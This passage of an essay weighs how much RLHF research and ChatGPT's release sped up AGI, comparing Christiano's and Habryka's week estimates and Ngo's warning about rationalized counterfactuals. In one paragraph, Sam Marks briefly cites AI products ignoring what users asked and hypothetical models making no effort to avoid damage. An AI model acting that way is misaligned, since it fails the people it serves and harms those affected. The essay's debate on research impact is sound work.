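He credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would be $5 billion or more.

Christiano had objected that too many other things had influenced investment for one product to matter so much. He later pointed out a flaw in this objection. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, many of the changes cancel out, so the typical net change is √100 × $10 billion, or $100 billion, rather than $1,000 billion. Many events could therefore each have had a $10 billion effect.

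Another reader thought the starting figure was too high, arguing that the large companies could not hire fast enough to spend that much in a year and would spend about $50 billion between them. With Habryka's $100 billion for startups and new organizations, total investment would be $150 billion. ChatGPT would then have to account for about 27 percent of the part that depends on products.

Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion once he understood how broadly Habryka defined investment. He thought this 2 to 5 percent increase in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. If progress rose in proportion to spending, one extra year at that level would gain 1 to 2.6 weeks, so he was assuming diminishing returns. Overall, he guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release.

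Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought much of the money ChatGPT attracted would go directly toward AGI and would therefore speed it up three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also expected the extra investment to last, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much worse.

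| Whose estimate | What it covers | Estimate | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work, 2017 to 2020 | A few days | One person's share of progress in AI |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | How soon something else would have had the same effect |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | How much more money aimed at AGI counts |

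The figures of a few days and 16 weeks aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Dividing Habryka's range by four, the midpoint of his multiplier range, gives an estimate for ChatGPT itself of 2 to 4 weeks, which is within Christiano's range. Habryka said he was very uncertain about the multiplier.

Christiano's figure of one to four weeks depends more on when, without ChatGPT, the public would have discovered how good the models were. He thought this would have happened by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, which came three and a half months after ChatGPT. If it would have taken two more years, his figure is probably too low.

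Neither estimate of ChatGPT's effect separates out the contribution of human feedback. If human feedback caused half of the effect Habryka estimates, it would account for 4 to 8 weeks, or less if another team would soon have done the same work. Christiano's estimate would imply a much smaller share, since he thinks imitation would have worked nearly as well. These figures don't include any benefit to safety.

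### Rationalization and the other side of the ledger

Ngo gives no estimate of his own. In *What just happened?* he argues that this way of reasoning invites people to deceive themselves, because the world might have gone so many ways that anyone who wants to do a piece of research can find one in which it helps. He notes that Christiano's defense did not originally mention ChatGPT, which had come out about two months earlier.

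Ngo also gives an example from his time at OpenAI. In 2022 or 2023 he heard Sam Altman argue that faster progress in algorithms would be safer because it would use up an overhang in computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add to that overhang. He concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives.

Ngo proposes treating appeals to such hard-to-check alternatives as rationalization by default, unless the person has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by publicly criticizing an employer. One reader objected that this would rule out too many good plans. People have to make choices whose effects depend on what others do, he argued, and he would rather they reasoned about this imperfectly than not at all. Ngo's rule helps in deciding whom to trust, but not in deciding whether the work did harm, because someone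 with a strong motive to believe something may still be right.

Sam Marks of Anthropic thought it almost inevitable that alignment research would speed up commercial AI, because many of the most obvious faults in AI products, such as ignoring what the user asked for, are alignment failures. A method that fixed deeper problems would probably fix some of these too, making the product more valuable. But he also wanted the benefits counted. His examples of how things could have gone worse included models that made no effort to avoid damage and models that were useless for work no program can check.

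Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but he attributed most of this to luck. Marks agreed that the effects of luck and useful safety work have to be separated, but neither had a way to do it. Irving, explaining why he joined the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that safety work in the labs both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments that the safety benefits outweighed the speedup were correct in many cases, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

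### Evidence that would help

All these estimates have the weakness of relying on a single course of events. ChatGPT launched with a better underlying model, a new interface and human feedback all at once, so no one can tell from its success how much each contributed. Most of the people making estimates had also helped with the work or had already argued against it.

A company could reduce some of the uncertainty by training two chatbots from the same model, spending the same amount on human work for each but using comparisons for only one. If it offered them to similar groups of users, it could measure how many came back, how many paid and how often each chatbot's responses embarrassed the company. That would test Christiano's claim about imitation much better than labelers' preferences do.

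Internal plans from before 2022 could show whether groups with no connection to OpenAI's safety team were already working on human feedback. Investment forecasts from before ChatGPT's release would be a better baseline than Habryka's reconstruction, though comparing actual investment with them would not separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other events in 2023.

For new research, people can at least record their expectations in advance. Ngo suggests that researchers publicly state the beliefs a decision depends on and say so when one turns out to be false. Christiano could have done this in 2018 with his mistaken belief about what model size would make debate work. A commenter who had worked on *Safetywashing*, a paper on safety benchmarks, proposed measuring how closely progress on each benchmark follows general capabilities. *Safetywashing* found that about half the benchmarks tested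 followed capabilities closely, including benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences. Such a measurement can identify research likely to speed up AI, but it can't show by how many weeks.
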